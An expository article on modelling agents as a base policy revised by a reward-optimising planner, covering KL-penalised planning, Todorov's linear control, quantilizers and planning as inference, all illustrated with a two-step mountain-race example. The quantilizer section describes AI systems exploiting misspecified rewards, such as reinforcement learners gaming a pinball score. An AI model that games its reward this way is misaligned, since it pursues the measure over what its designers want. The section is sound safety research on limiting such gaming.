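# Modelling an agent as a base policy and a planner that optimises reward

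## A policy over actions and a planner that revises it

In decision theory and reinforcement learning, an agent is anything that acts repeatedly and whose actions lead to better or worse results, such as a person, an animal, a chess program or a language model. One way to model an agent is to divide it into a base policy and a planner. The base policy gives the probability of each action in each situation before the agent weighs consequences. The planner revises those probabilities to increase the expected sum of rewards, and the agent acts on the revised probabilities. Different literatures call the base policy the prior, default, reference or passive policy, and they use "planner" in at least three ways.

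The model is usually set in a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s,a) that measures how good that action is in that state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Murphy (2025) notes in his survey *Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption loses no generality, because one can always enlarge the state to include the whole history.

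A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and their discounted sum is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the process ends at the next step. Problems with a known, fixed length don't need discounting, so γ can be set to 1.

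### A race in two steps

Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, use a small MDP that is useful for comparing planners. A runner in a mountain race starts at a fork. One trail climbs to a ridge, the other drops into a forest, and each forks again. On the ridge, one turn leads quickly to the finish, and the runner always wins. The other ends in a chasm, and the runner always fails. In the forest, both turns reach the finish more slowly, and the runner wins with probability 3/4 on either one.

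The runner makes two choices, and the only thing left to chance is whether a slow finish wins. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, so with γ = 1 the expected return is the probability of winning.

Suppose the base policy chooses uniformly at random at every fork. The four routes are then equally likely, with winning probabilities 1, 0, 3/4 and 3/4, so the policy wins with probability 5/8. The best policy takes the ridge and then the winning turn, and it always wins. A planner that starts from the uniform policy can therefore raise the probability of winning by at most 3/8.

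### Values and the Bellman equation

Listing every route works for a race with four of them. Longer problems need a way to build up the worth of a policy one step at a time, and two functions do this. The value Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s onward when the agent follows π. The action value Qπ(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows π only afterwards. Averaging the action values by the policy's own probabilities gives back the value:

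Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Qπ(s,a)

The Bellman equation ties the value of one state to the values of the states that can follow it:

Qπ(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Vπ(s′)

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads. For the best possible policy the average over actions becomes a maximum:

V∗(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V∗(s′) ]

In the race, we calculate the values backwards from the end. Under the coin-toss policy, the ridge is worth (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 and the forest 3/4, so the start is worth (1/2 + 3/4)/2 = 5/8, as before. Under the best policy, the ridge is worth 1 and the forest is still worth 3/4, so the start is worth the larger of the two, which is 1.

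Which trail is the better first choice depends on the policy assumed for the second. If the runner will toss a coin on the ridge, the forest is better, at 3/4 against 1/2, but if the runner will turn the correct way there, the ridge is better, at 1 against 3/4. Karwowski and Douglas therefore distinguish the best action when later choices follow the base policy from the best action when they follow the revised policy itself. If a planner chooses actions on the first assumption but the agent then follows the revised policy, the planner has the defect they call incoherence.

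### How far a policy has moved

Some planners raise reward without limit, and others charge for moving away from the base policy. The second kind of planner needs a measure of distance, and the common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a revised policy π and a base policy π0 in state s it is

KL(π‖π0) = Σₐ π(a|s) log [ π(a|s) / π0(a|s) ]

The divergence averages the logarithm of each action's new probability divided by its old one, weighting each action by its new probability. It is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. Moving from an even choice between two actions to probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 gives a divergence of 0.13 (in natural logarithms), and moving from an even choice to certainty gives log 2, about 0.69. The measure is not symmetric. The divergence is infinite if the revised policy ever takes an action to which the base policy gives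 zero probability, as happens when moving from certainty back to an even choice.

The total divergence over an episode is the sum of the divergences at each state, weighted by how often the revised policy visits that state. The table applies this to four policies for the race. All four decide the forest turn by a coin toss because the choice makes no difference.

| First choice | Turn on the ridge | Probability of winning | KL divergence from coin tosses |
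|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Coin toss | 5/8 | 0 |
| Forest | Coin toss (never reached) | 3/4 | 0.69 |
| Coin toss | Winning turn | 7/8 | 0.35 |
| Ridge | Winning turn | 1 | 1.39 |

The policy that corrects only the turn at the ridge wins more often than the one that heads for the forest. It also has half the divergence, because the runner reaches the ridge only half the time. The policy that always wins has the highest divergence of the four.

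### The decomposition as a function

With these pieces the two-part model fits on one line:

π1 = Plan(π0, R, M)

Here π0 is the base policy, R is the reward function, and M is a world model, which consists of the states, actions and transition rule without the reward. Plan is the planner, and π1 is the improved policy it returns.

A planner with a perfect model and unlimited computation would return the best policy whatever it started from, so it would not need the base policy π0. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) make this point formally in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*. They define optimal improvement as the update that gives the highest attainable value in every state, and observe that with no constraint on the update, this amounts to solving the MDP.

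According to Murphy, the computation needed for an exact solution often grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, but the number of states becomes very large when a state combines many separate variables. A planner with limited computation can revise the policy in only some states and keep the base policy in the rest. Oren and colleagues prove that the best improvement under this restriction is the solution to a smaller problem. This problem keeps only the states open to revision and replaces each excursion outside them with a single long transition, during which the agent follows the base policy.

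The race shows this on a small scale. If the planner can revise only the choice at the start, the ridge wins just 1/2 of the time, so its best choice is the forest, which wins 3/4 of the time. If it can revise only the ridge turn, the runner wins 7/8 of the time. If it can revise both, the runner always wins. In the two restricted cases, the result depends on the base policy because it still determines the choice that the planner can't revise.

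Another reason to keep π0 is that the planner's estimates can be wrong. Oren and colleagues use a prior over candidate policies in which a candidate's weight falls exponentially with its KL divergence from the current policy. They reason that the current policy already contains what the agent has learned, so without further information a policy near it is the safer guess. This is a modelling choice with no guarantee, because a bad base policy would pull the planner towards bad actions just as strongly.

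### Three meanings of "planner"

Much of the confusion over the word comes from authors who hold different inputs of Plan fixed.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, fix the world model and let the reward vary. Their planner is a function from reward functions to policies. Because they want to infer what people value from what people do, the planner has to include everything that connects a person's goals to their conduct, including "all the rationality, irrationality, and biases of the human". Any base policy is hidden inside this function. One of their examples is a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward. In the race, it would make the winning turn on the ridge but would rank the two trails equally at the start, where neither gives an immediate reward. Even a function that ignores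 the reward and always returns the same policy counts as a planner. They prove that a policy has no unique decomposition into planner and reward, and this broad definition of a planner is one reason why.

Oren and colleagues vary the policy rather than the MDP. They study policy improvement operators, which take a policy and return another whose value is at least as high in every state and strictly higher in at least one, unless the original was already optimal. A function that ignores reward does not meet this definition. The definition does not require a world model, however, and the operators they list include the greedy step in Q-learning, a method that learns action values from experience.

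Policy iteration, a classical algorithm that Murphy describes, uses such an operator. It computes the action values of the current policy, switches every state to the action with the highest value, and repeats. Suppose the runner in the race starts by choosing every turn with a coin toss. The first round picks the winning turn on the ridge, but it picks the forest at the start because the ridge is worth only 1/2 under coin tosses. This policy wins 3/4 of the time, up from 5/8. In the second round the ridge is worth 1, so the policy switches to the ridge at the start and the runner always wins. A third round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. No round can lower the value of any state, and an MDP with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic policies, so the algorithm must reach an optimal one.

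In the work that Karwowski and Douglas build on, the planner is an inference. The base policy is a prior probability over actions, success is a piece of evidence, and the revised policy is the posterior, the probability of each action given that the agent succeeds:

π(a|s) = p(a|s, success) = p(success|s,a) π0(a|s) / p(success|s)

The revision here is just Bayes' rule. It needs the reward, the world model and the policy assumed for later steps, because the chance of success depends on all three. An action that the prior π0 never takes also has probability zero under the improved policy, however good it is.

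| Meaning | What goes in | What comes out | Must it improve on the policy it starts from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map from rewards to policies (Armstrong and Mindermann) | A reward function | A policy, possibly a biased one | No |
| Improvement operator (Oren and colleagues) | A policy | A better policy | Yes, by definition |
| Inference (Karwowski and Douglas) | A prior over actions and a condition of success | The posterior over actions | Not by definition |

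The base-policy model takes its prior from the inference view and its requirement for improvement from the operator view. It also borrows Armstrong and Mindermann's idea that one fixed procedure can work for many different rewards.

### Planning and learning

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* defines planning, in a sense close to ordinary usage, as any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy for the environment the model describes. The model can list all possible next states with their probabilities, or it can just generate one possible next state at a time, which is enough to simulate whole episodes. The chapter warns that different fields use the word "planning" differently, and Murphy adds that some writers use it for computing a sequence of actions instead of a policy.

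Murphy contrasts planning with learning, which works from samples of experience without an explicit model. A runner with a map of the race can compute that choosing by coin toss wins 5/8 of the time. A runner without a map has to race repeatedly and average the results. After a hundred races, the estimate would still typically be off by about 0.05. Both planning and learning can improve the policy, but they differ in whether the agent can find out the consequences of an action without taking it.

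In practice, the line between learning and planning is blurred. Many learning systems store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Oren and colleagues regard such a buffer as an implicit model, and they regard training to convergence on a buffer that holds every transition in the environment as a form of planning. The two-part model does not require a sharp boundary here, but the planner must have some access to consequences, whether from an explicit model or from stored experience.

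### Where base policies come from

The uniform policy of the race is the simplest base policy, and theorists often assume it for convenience. In the inference view, this assumption is less restrictive than one might expect. Karwowski and Douglas describe a known trick in which adding log π0(a|s) to the reward makes a uniform prior give the same posterior as the original prior π0 with the original reward. A tendency to take an action can therefore be represented mathematically as a reward for taking it, and vice versa, although the two mean different things about the agent.

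Imitation gives a more informative starting point. A program trained to reproduce recorded choices learns to make each choice about as often as it appears in the record, including the mistakes. Language models fit this description, since their initial training teaches them to continue text that people wrote. Karwowski and Douglas cite Jacob Andreas's argument that such text is a product of human action, so a model of it is partly a model of agents. For a person or an animal, the obvious candidate for the base policy is habit, meaning what they do in a familiar situation without weighing the consequences.

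The prior can also come from earlier planning. Karwowski and Douglas study what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own revised actions, so that each improved policy becomes the next prior. This is mathematically possible because a prior and a policy both assign a probability to each action in each state. They differ only in their roles, since the planner changes the policy while the prior stays fixed.

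## Reweighting the base policy by expected reward

A planner that pays for every departure from the base policy π0 depends on it even with a perfect model and unlimited computation, because a departure is worth making only if it earns more than it costs. The usual price is proportional to the KL divergence, so the planner looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = expected return − β KL(π‖π0)

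The temperature β is the penalty for each unit of divergence. In the mountain race, where the return is the probability of winning, β = 0.1 means that one unit of divergence lowers the planner's objective as much as a fall of ten percentage points in that probability. The problem has an exact solution, in which the planner multiplies the base probability of each action by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

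### One decision

If the agent decides only once, the objective is

J(π) = Σₐ π(a) R(a) − β Σₐ π(a) log [ π(a) / π0(a) ]

and the policy that maximises it is

π∗(a) = π0(a) exp(R(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σₐ π0(a) exp(R(a)/β)

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, proved the same result for costs instead of rewards, and his steps carry over. Each reward R(a) equals β log exp(R(a)/β), so the two sums merge into one:

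J(π) = −β Σₐ π(a) log [ π(a) / (π0(a) exp(R(a)/β)) ]

By the definition of π∗, the denominator equals Z π∗(a):

J(π) = −β Σₐ π(a) log [ π(a) / (Z π∗(a)) ]

Z is the same for every action and the probabilities π(a) add up to 1, so log Z comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π∗)

Only the last term depends on π. It remains to show that a KL divergence is never negative, which follows from the fact that log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x. Summing over the actions that π takes,

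−KL(π‖π∗) = Σₐ π(a) log [ π∗(a) / π(a) ] ≤ Σₐ [ π∗(a) − π(a) ] ≤ 0

Equality holds only when the two policies agree. The best policy is therefore π∗, and it achieves J = β log Z.

When the agent compares two actions, only the difference in their rewards matters:

π∗(a) / π∗(b) = [ π0(a) / π0(b) ] × exp[ (R(a) − R(b)) / β ]

Todorov illustrates the trade-off with a fair coin that gives a reward of −1 for heads and 0 for tails. At β = 1, the optimal controller biases the coin so that heads come up 27% of the time, since 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. It could rule out heads altogether, but going from 27% to zero would add more to the divergence penalty than to the expected reward. The solution also has the form of Bayes' rule, with exp(R(a)/β) in place of the likelihood, and planning as inference starts from this resemblance.

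### Several decisions

In a longer episode the planner works backwards. At the last decision the result above applies as it stands, and β log Z is the most the agent can obtain from that state once it has paid the price. One step earlier, an action brings its immediate reward plus this amount for whichever state follows, and the same proof applies with that sum in place of R(a). Repeating the step gives three equations, which Tirumala, Noh and colleagues (2019) use in *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL*, with α for β:

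Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = β log Σₐ π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

π∗(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp[ (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / β ]

Q is now the soft action value and V the soft value, which, unlike ordinary values, subtract a penalty for all later departures from π0. The soft value of a state lies between the average of its action values under the base policy and the largest of them. It approaches the average as β rises and the maximum as β falls. The Bellman equations for the base policy and the best policy are therefore limiting cases of the same equation.

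The resulting policy is coherent, because the values at each step assume that the agent will follow the same revised policy later, price included.

### The race at different prices

Take the coin-toss base policy again. A slow finish through the forest wins or loses by luck, which the runner can't influence, so both forest turns count as their expected reward of 0.75. Neither turn is better than the other, so the runner keeps tossing a coin there and pays nothing. On the ridge the rewards are 1 and 0. The soft values are therefore

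V(forest) = 0.75

V(ridge) = β log [ (exp(1/β) + 1) / 2 ]

The two trails have equal base probabilities at the start, so the planner takes the ridge with probability

π∗(ridge) = A / (A + B), where A = (exp(1/β) + 1)/2 and B = exp(0.75/β)

At β = 1, A is (2.718 + 1)/2 = 1.859 and B is 2.117, so the ridge gets 1.859/3.976, or 47%. At β = 0.1, A is (22,026 + 1)/2 ≈ 11,014 and B is 1,808, so the ridge gets 11,014/12,822, or 86%.

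The preference flips where A = B. If we write y for exp(0.25/β), this condition becomes y⁴ − 2y³ + 1 = 0, which factors into (y − 1)(y³ − y² − y − 1) = 0. The root y = 1 corresponds to an infinite temperature. The only other positive root is y ≈ 1.839, which gives β = 0.25/log 1.839 = 0.25/0.609 ≈ 0.41.

| β | Winning turn, once on the ridge | Ridge at the start | Probability of winning | KL divergence from coin tosses |
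|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 49% | 64% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 73% | 47% | 74% | 0.05 |
| 0.41 | 92% | 50% | 83% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 86% | 96% | 0.88 |

The turn on the ridge has the same form as Todorov's coin, with gains in place of costs, so the runner turns correctly 73% of the time when β = 1. A runner who turns wrongly about a quarter of the time has less reason to climb to the ridge. As β falls from a high level, the probability of choosing the ridge first drops, to just under 47% near β = 0.9, and then rises once the runner is likely enough to turn correctly.

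Even at β = 0.1, the planner doesn't always take the best route. Doing so would win every race, but the divergence would be 1.39, giving a net result of 1 − 0.139 = 0.861. The policy in the table wins a little less often but has a higher net result of 0.877.

Coherence also makes a large difference in the race. Suppose a planner reweights the first choice by the base policy's action values, as if the runner would toss a coin on the ridge. It values the ridge at 1/2 and the alternative at 3/4, so at β = 0.1 it takes the ridge only 8% of the time instead of 86%. This is the incoherence that Karwowski and Douglas describe, and here a low temperature makes it worse.

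### The limits of temperature

At a very high temperature, every exponential is close to 1, and the planner returns almost exactly the base policy. At a very low temperature, nearly all the probability goes to the actions with the highest value. If several actions tie for the highest value, they share this probability in their base proportions, so the base policy still determines the choice among them. This happens at the forest turns, where the runner tosses a coin at every temperature.

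With a uniform base policy over n actions, the divergence equals log n minus the entropy of the revised policy, H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a), which measures how spread out its choices are. Subtracting the KL penalty is then the same, apart from a constant, as adding a bonus of β for each unit of entropy. This version is called maximum-entropy control in reinforcement learning, and Tirumala and colleagues treat it as a special case of the KL objective. If some states offer more actions than others, or some routes take more steps, the log n terms no longer cancel, and the two objectives can favour different policies. In the race, every route has two choices between two actions, so the two objectives agree.

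An action that the base policy never takes has zero probability at any temperature, because the formula multiplies its base probability of zero by a finite number. A rare action can still become likely if its reward is high enough. If the base policy takes one of two actions once in a thousand times, a reward about 6.9β higher than the other's makes that action equally likely, because log 999 is about 6.9.

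Todorov regards this exclusion as useful in control problems, since it stops the controller from making physically impossible moves or jumping straight to the goal. But *Actor-Critic for Linearly-Solvable Continuous MDP with Partially Known Dynamics* (2017) notes that if a system moves deterministically without control, the exclusion also prevents control from changing how it moves. Similarly, a planner of this kind can't improve a base policy that always takes the same action in each state, however bad that action is.

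### Problems that become linear

Todorov showed that for a certain class of problems, the logarithm and exponentials in the soft value make the calculation easier than an ordinary maximum would. His controller directly chooses the probabilities of the next state, written u(x′|x), rather than choosing from a list of actions. It incurs a cost q(x) for being in state x, plus the divergence of u from the passive dynamics p(x′|x), which describe how the system moves when nobody controls it. The passive dynamics serve as the base policy. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) notes that without the divergence term, the controller would simply jump to the state with the lowest cost.

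Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x to a goal state. Todorov sets β to 1, and *KL-learning* (2011) writes the weight on the control cost explicitly. The result for a single decision, with costs in place of rewards, gives

v(x) = q(x) − log Σₓ′ p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′))

The unknown v appears inside exponentials and a logarithm, so the equation is not linear. Todorov defines the desirability of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is large where the remaining cost is small. Changing the signs and exponentiating both sides removes the logarithm and turns the addition of q into multiplication by a known number:

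z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σₓ′ p(x′|x) z(x′)

The equations are now linear in the unknown values of z. There is one equation for each state, and the values at the goal states are known, so a standard linear solver can find the rest. The optimal controller then chooses next states in proportion to p(x′|x) z(x′). Policy iteration solves a linear system for every policy it evaluates, whereas Todorov's method solves only one in total, which he calls half a step of policy iteration.

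Two conditions make this possible. The first is that there is no discounting. With a discount factor γ, the sum contains z(x′)^γ, and Todorov's supplementary derivation shows that this case stays nonlinear. The second is that the controller can choose the transitions. In an ordinary MDP, where the agent is penalised for departing from π0 but cannot alter the transition rule, the exponential of V contains the exponential of an expected value. This equals the expected value of an exponential only if each action leads to a known next state, a restriction that is unnecessary when the controller chooses the transitions.

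Todorov's method computed shortest paths on a map of 190,914 internet routers about five times faster than dynamic programming, the standard backward calculation. To find these paths, he made the cost per step so large that the control cost hardly mattered, which amounts to lowering the temperature. If the cost per step was too large, the desirabilities became too small for the computer to represent. In a simulation of a car parking on a hill, his method reached the same performance as policy iteration about ten times faster.

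Todorov also approximated ordinary MDPs by choosing q and p so that each original action kept its cost. On a machine-repair problem with 100 levels of wear, the resulting policy performed 0.9% worse than the optimal policy, while random choices performed 64% worse. He had no theoretical bound on the error, so the approximation may be less accurate on other problems.

Because the equation is linear, an agent that has solved several tasks differing only in their final costs can solve some new ones by taking a weighted sum of the desirabilities. This works for any new task whose exp(−final cost) is the same weighted sum of the old tasks' exp(−final cost) values. Unfolding the equation also shows that z(x) is the average of exp(−total state cost) over paths that start at x and follow the passive dynamics, so an agent can estimate the value of optimal behaviour by watching uncontrolled behaviour.

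We can check that last point on the race, using rewards in place of costs and treating the forest as a certain reward of 0.75. At β = 1, the average of exp(reward) over the four coin-toss routes is (2.718 + 1 + 2.117 + 2.117)/4 = 1.988. Its logarithm, 0.687, matches the soft value at the start, which is the revised policy's 74.1% chance of winning minus its divergence of 0.054 from the base policy.

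Todorov names several limitations, and considers the most significant to be the requirement that control and noise can cause the same transitions. The forest route doesn't meet this requirement. If the model treats luck at the slow finish as part of the passive dynamics, the controller can bias the luck as well, subject to a penalty. The penalty is log(4/3) = 0.29 for turning a 3/4 chance into a certainty, compared with log 2 = 0.69 for making sure of the right turn on the ridge. The controller is then more likely to choose the forest at every temperature, by 60% to 40% in the low-temperature limit. A real runner can't influence luck, so the action-based version is the better model of the race.

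### What the price could represent

The mathematics doesn't determine what the divergence penalty represents, and three research traditions interpret it differently. For Todorov, it represents the effort of control. In systems that move continuously under random noise, the divergence over a short time h equals h‖u‖²/2σ², where u is the control force and σ is the size of the noise. Engineers already use squared force as a measure of energy, so in these systems the interpretation is more than an analogy. However, the penalty also depends on the noise. Halving the noise quadruples the penalty for the same force, though a motor would use no more fuel. Todorov suggests compensating by raising the state costs, which works within the limits of numerical precision.

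Another tradition treats the divergence as a measure of how much information the agent processes. Tirumala and colleagues cite Tishby and Polani (2011) and Ortega and Braun (2013) among the work in this area, also called information-theoretic bounded rationality. The agent chooses as well as it can with a limited capacity to tailor its actions to its circumstances. Dividing the divergence by log 2 expresses it in bits. The best route in the race is one of four to which the base policy gives equal probability, so always choosing it gives a divergence of two bits, or the 1.39 nats calculated earlier. On this reading, β is the reward the agent needs for each unit of information, and a high β describes an agent with little capacity.

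The information reading also determines which base policy is best: the one from which the revised policies diverge least on average. Suppose a runner faces two courses equally often, and the winning turn is left on one and right on the other. A runner who always turns correctly goes left half the time, so the best base policy turns left or right with equal probability, and the revised policy diverges from it by one bit on each course. If the winning turn is left on both courses, the best base policy always turns left, and the divergence is zero. In general, the best base policy is the average of the revised policies over the situations the agent meets. The average divergence from it is the mutual information between situation and action, a standard measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

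This penalty measures how precise the choice is, which can differ greatly from the effort of working it out. If a chess player is deciding between two moves that are equally likely under the base policy, the penalty is at most one bit, whether the decision takes a second or an hour. The model therefore fits limits on how finely an agent can adapt its behaviour better than limits on thinking time.

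In robotics and simulated control, the penalty for diverging from the base policy is a way to make behaviour reusable. Galashov and colleagues (2019), whose approach Tirumala and colleagues extend, train a default policy alongside the agent's policy but hide some information from the default, such as which task the agent is doing. The default learns to predict the agent's actions without that information, so it picks up what the tasks have in common. A simulated robot that walks to many different targets might learn a default of walking towards no particular target. The penalty then steers learning on a new task towards movements that worked before. Hiding information is essential because a default with access to all the information and the ability to represent any policy would copy the agent, and the divergence would fall to zero and have no effect.

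Tirumala and colleagues tested a version in which both policies have two levels. A high-level controller receives information about the task and sends an abstract command to a low-level controller, which turns it into movements without receiving that information. They used three simulated bodies: a ball with 2 actuators, a four-legged "ant" with 8 and a larger quadruped with 12. The tasks included walking to a target, jumping a gap and pushing boxes to marked places, with reward only for success. Penalising divergence from a learned default sped up learning considerably, and the two-level version matched or outperformed a single-level one. Its advantage grew on harder tasks, such as moving the indicated one of two boxes to the indicated one of two targets.

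The transfer experiments test the idea of a reusable default more directly. After learning to push one box to one target, the ant had to push a box to whichever of three targets the task indicated. The two-level default helped more than the single-level default. The final policy also diverged less from it (2.64 against 11.35), which suggests that the two-level default already contained more of the required behaviour. When the new task required jumping over a gap, however, learning succeeded consistently only if the low-level controller could depart from its default too, so a default that makes familiar movements easier to reuse can also hinder unfamiliar ones.

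In another experiment, the researchers moved the high-level controller from the ant to the quadruped, which had to learn new leg movements. Success was rare in this task, but the penalty for diverging from the default gave the learner frequent feedback, and the combination worked best of the options they tried. The researchers designed the tasks to have overlapping solutions and tuned the penalty separately for each one. The results are good evidence that a shared default helps when tasks share structure, but little evidence of how often that happens outside the simulations.

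How we judge an agent depends on how we interpret the divergence. If it measures real effort or scarce capacity, the agent should take it into account, and the net value J measures its success. If divergence is an aid to learning, only the return counts, and Tirumala and colleagues therefore plot the return when they compare methods. In the race at β = 1, the same policy has a net value of 0.69 and a return of 0.74.

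### Quantilizers

A KL penalty limits the average departure from the base policy, but it can still allow a particular action to become vastly more likely. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a planner that limits how much more likely any action can become. She was concerned about AI systems whose reward omits something their designers care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work, gives the example of a system that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Her q-quantilizer ranks actions by expected reward and samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the best tenth of what the base policy would do.

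*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives an exact definition of quantilization. The cut-off is the action at which the base probability, added up from the top of the ranking, reaches q. Each action above the cut-off gets probability π0(a)/q, each action below it gets zero, and the action at the cut-off gets the remaining probability. At q = 1 the result is the base policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a policy that always takes the best action with nonzero base probability.

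The central guarantee concerns costs missing from the reward. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, and write πq for the quantilizer's policy. No action has a probability under πq greater than π0(a)/q. This is true by definition above and below the cut-off. The actions down to and including the cut-off have a total base probability of at least q, so dividing their base probabilities by q would give a total of at least 1. The remainder left for the cut-off action is therefore no more than its own π0(a)/q. Multiplying each side by c(a) and adding over actions gives

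Σₐ πq(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ π0(a) c(a)

The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base policy, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. The proof doesn't depend on the details of the cost function, so the designer doesn't have to know what the cost is. The quantilizer also has the highest expected reward of any policy under the same cap on each action's probability, because it gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows.

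Suppose the base policy chooses evenly among 1,000 plans, one of which causes damage of 500 that the reward ignores. The base policy's expected damage is 0.5. If the harmful plan also has the highest reward, a maximiser always picks it and causes damage of 500. A 0.1-quantilizer picks it one time in a hundred, so its expected damage is 5, exactly the tenfold limit.

A planner with a KL penalty does much worse if the harmful plan's reward is extreme. Suppose that plan scores 10 and the others score between 0 and 1. At β = 1, the harmful plan has a weight of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026, and the other 999 together have at most 999e ≈ 2,716, so the planner chooses the harmful plan at least 89% of the time, with expected damage of at least 445. The quantilizer uses only the ranking, so a score of 10 has no more influence than a score of 1.01. A planner with a KL penalty has a comparable guarantee only when rewards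 have a known range. It can then multiply the probability of an action by at most exp(range/β), which is 2.7 in the race at β = 1.

The quantilizer's guarantee is weak if the base policy's expected harm is already high, because ten times that harm may be intolerable. The guarantee also assumes that harm is never negative, so it can fail when actions have hidden benefits. Suppose the base policy chooses evenly between one action with a hidden harm of 100 and another with a hidden benefit of 100. Its average hidden effect is zero, yet a quantilizer that settles on the first action does harm of 100. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation of the base policy has a guarantee. When hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either imitation or plain optimisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer between them.

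MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Judging from the proof, one reason may be that the cap on probabilities compounds across decisions. If an agent quantilizes each of ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, a sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base policy, so the cap hardly restricts the agent. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this. In the race, a 0.5-quantilizer over complete routes chooses the sure win half the time and a forest route otherwise, so it wins 7/8 of its races, and no route becomes more than twice as likely as under the base policy.

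Carey tested the method in three simulated games, giving the agents a misleading reward and judging them by a different one. In Mountain Car, where the real aim is to reach the finish quickly, the misleading reward was distance to the right. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot should move forward without falling, it was forward lean. In Video Pinball, it was the ordinary score, which didn't account for the designer's objection to a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. Reinforcement learners that maximised the misleading reward exploited it in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers.

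Plain imitation of all the demonstrations was harder to beat. The 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat it in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. Pinball was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied, because the hidden effect there could only be a penalty. The experiments used five random seeds and learned approximations of the quantilizer, so they don't test the theorem itself. They support quantilizing as protection against exploiting a bad reward, but give only weak evidence that it improves on the behaviour it starts from.

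## Planning as inference: conditioning the base policy on success

Planning as inference treats the reweighting formula, which resembles Bayes' rule, as an actual Bayesian update. The planner conditions on the agent's success and computes how probable each action would then be. This is useful in practice because planners can use the many exact and approximate methods that statisticians already have for computing posteriors.

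Hagai Attias proposed the idea in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (2003). *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) classifies his method as a search for the single most probable course of events. Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey (2006) instead made the policy an adjustable part of the model and tuned it to maximise the probability of reward. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues accept that this method is exact but would call it planning as learning, because inference normally leaves a model's parameters unchanged. Matthew Botvinick and Toussaint brought the approach to cognitive science in *Planning as inference* (2012). Levine's version, in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), has become a standard reference in reinforcement learning.

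### Success as evidence

Levine adds a yes-or-no variable Oₜ, the optimality variable, to every time step of the MDP. It equals 1 if the step is "optimal", with a probability that depends on the reward:

p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(R(sₜ,aₜ))

A probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them achieves this, and dividing the reward by β inside the exponential brings back the temperature. Nobody observes the optimality variables. The planner simply assumes that they all equal 1. Each step then contributes a factor exp(R), so a trajectory τ has the posterior probability

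p(τ | success) ∝ p0(τ) exp(Σₜ R(sₜ,aₜ))

where p0(τ) is its probability under the base policy and the transition rule.

To extract a policy, the planner works backwards. Let b(s,a) be the probability that every step from now on is optimal if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the base policy afterwards. Let b(s) be the same probability before the agent has chosen. Then

b(s,a) = exp(R(s,a)) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) b(s′)

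b(s) = Σₐ π0(a|s) b(s,a)

and Bayes' rule gives the improved policy:

π(a|s) = π0(a|s) b(s,a) / b(s)

Earlier steps drop out because of the Markov property. If we write Q for log b(s,a) and V for log b(s), the first equation becomes

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + log Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) exp(V(s′))

Conditioning and reweighting give the same policy when each action leads to one known state, because the logarithm and the exponential then cancel, leaving the soft Bellman equation of the KL-penalised problem at β = 1. The two policies differ when an action's outcome is random.

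### The race, conditioned on winning

In the mountain race, let success mean winning, so that a win has weight 1 and a loss has weight 0. Under coin tosses the ridge wins 1/2 of the time and the forest 3/4, for an overall chance of 5/8. Bayes' rule gives

π(ridge) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (5/8) = 40%

π(forest) = (1/2 × 3/4) / (5/8) = 60%

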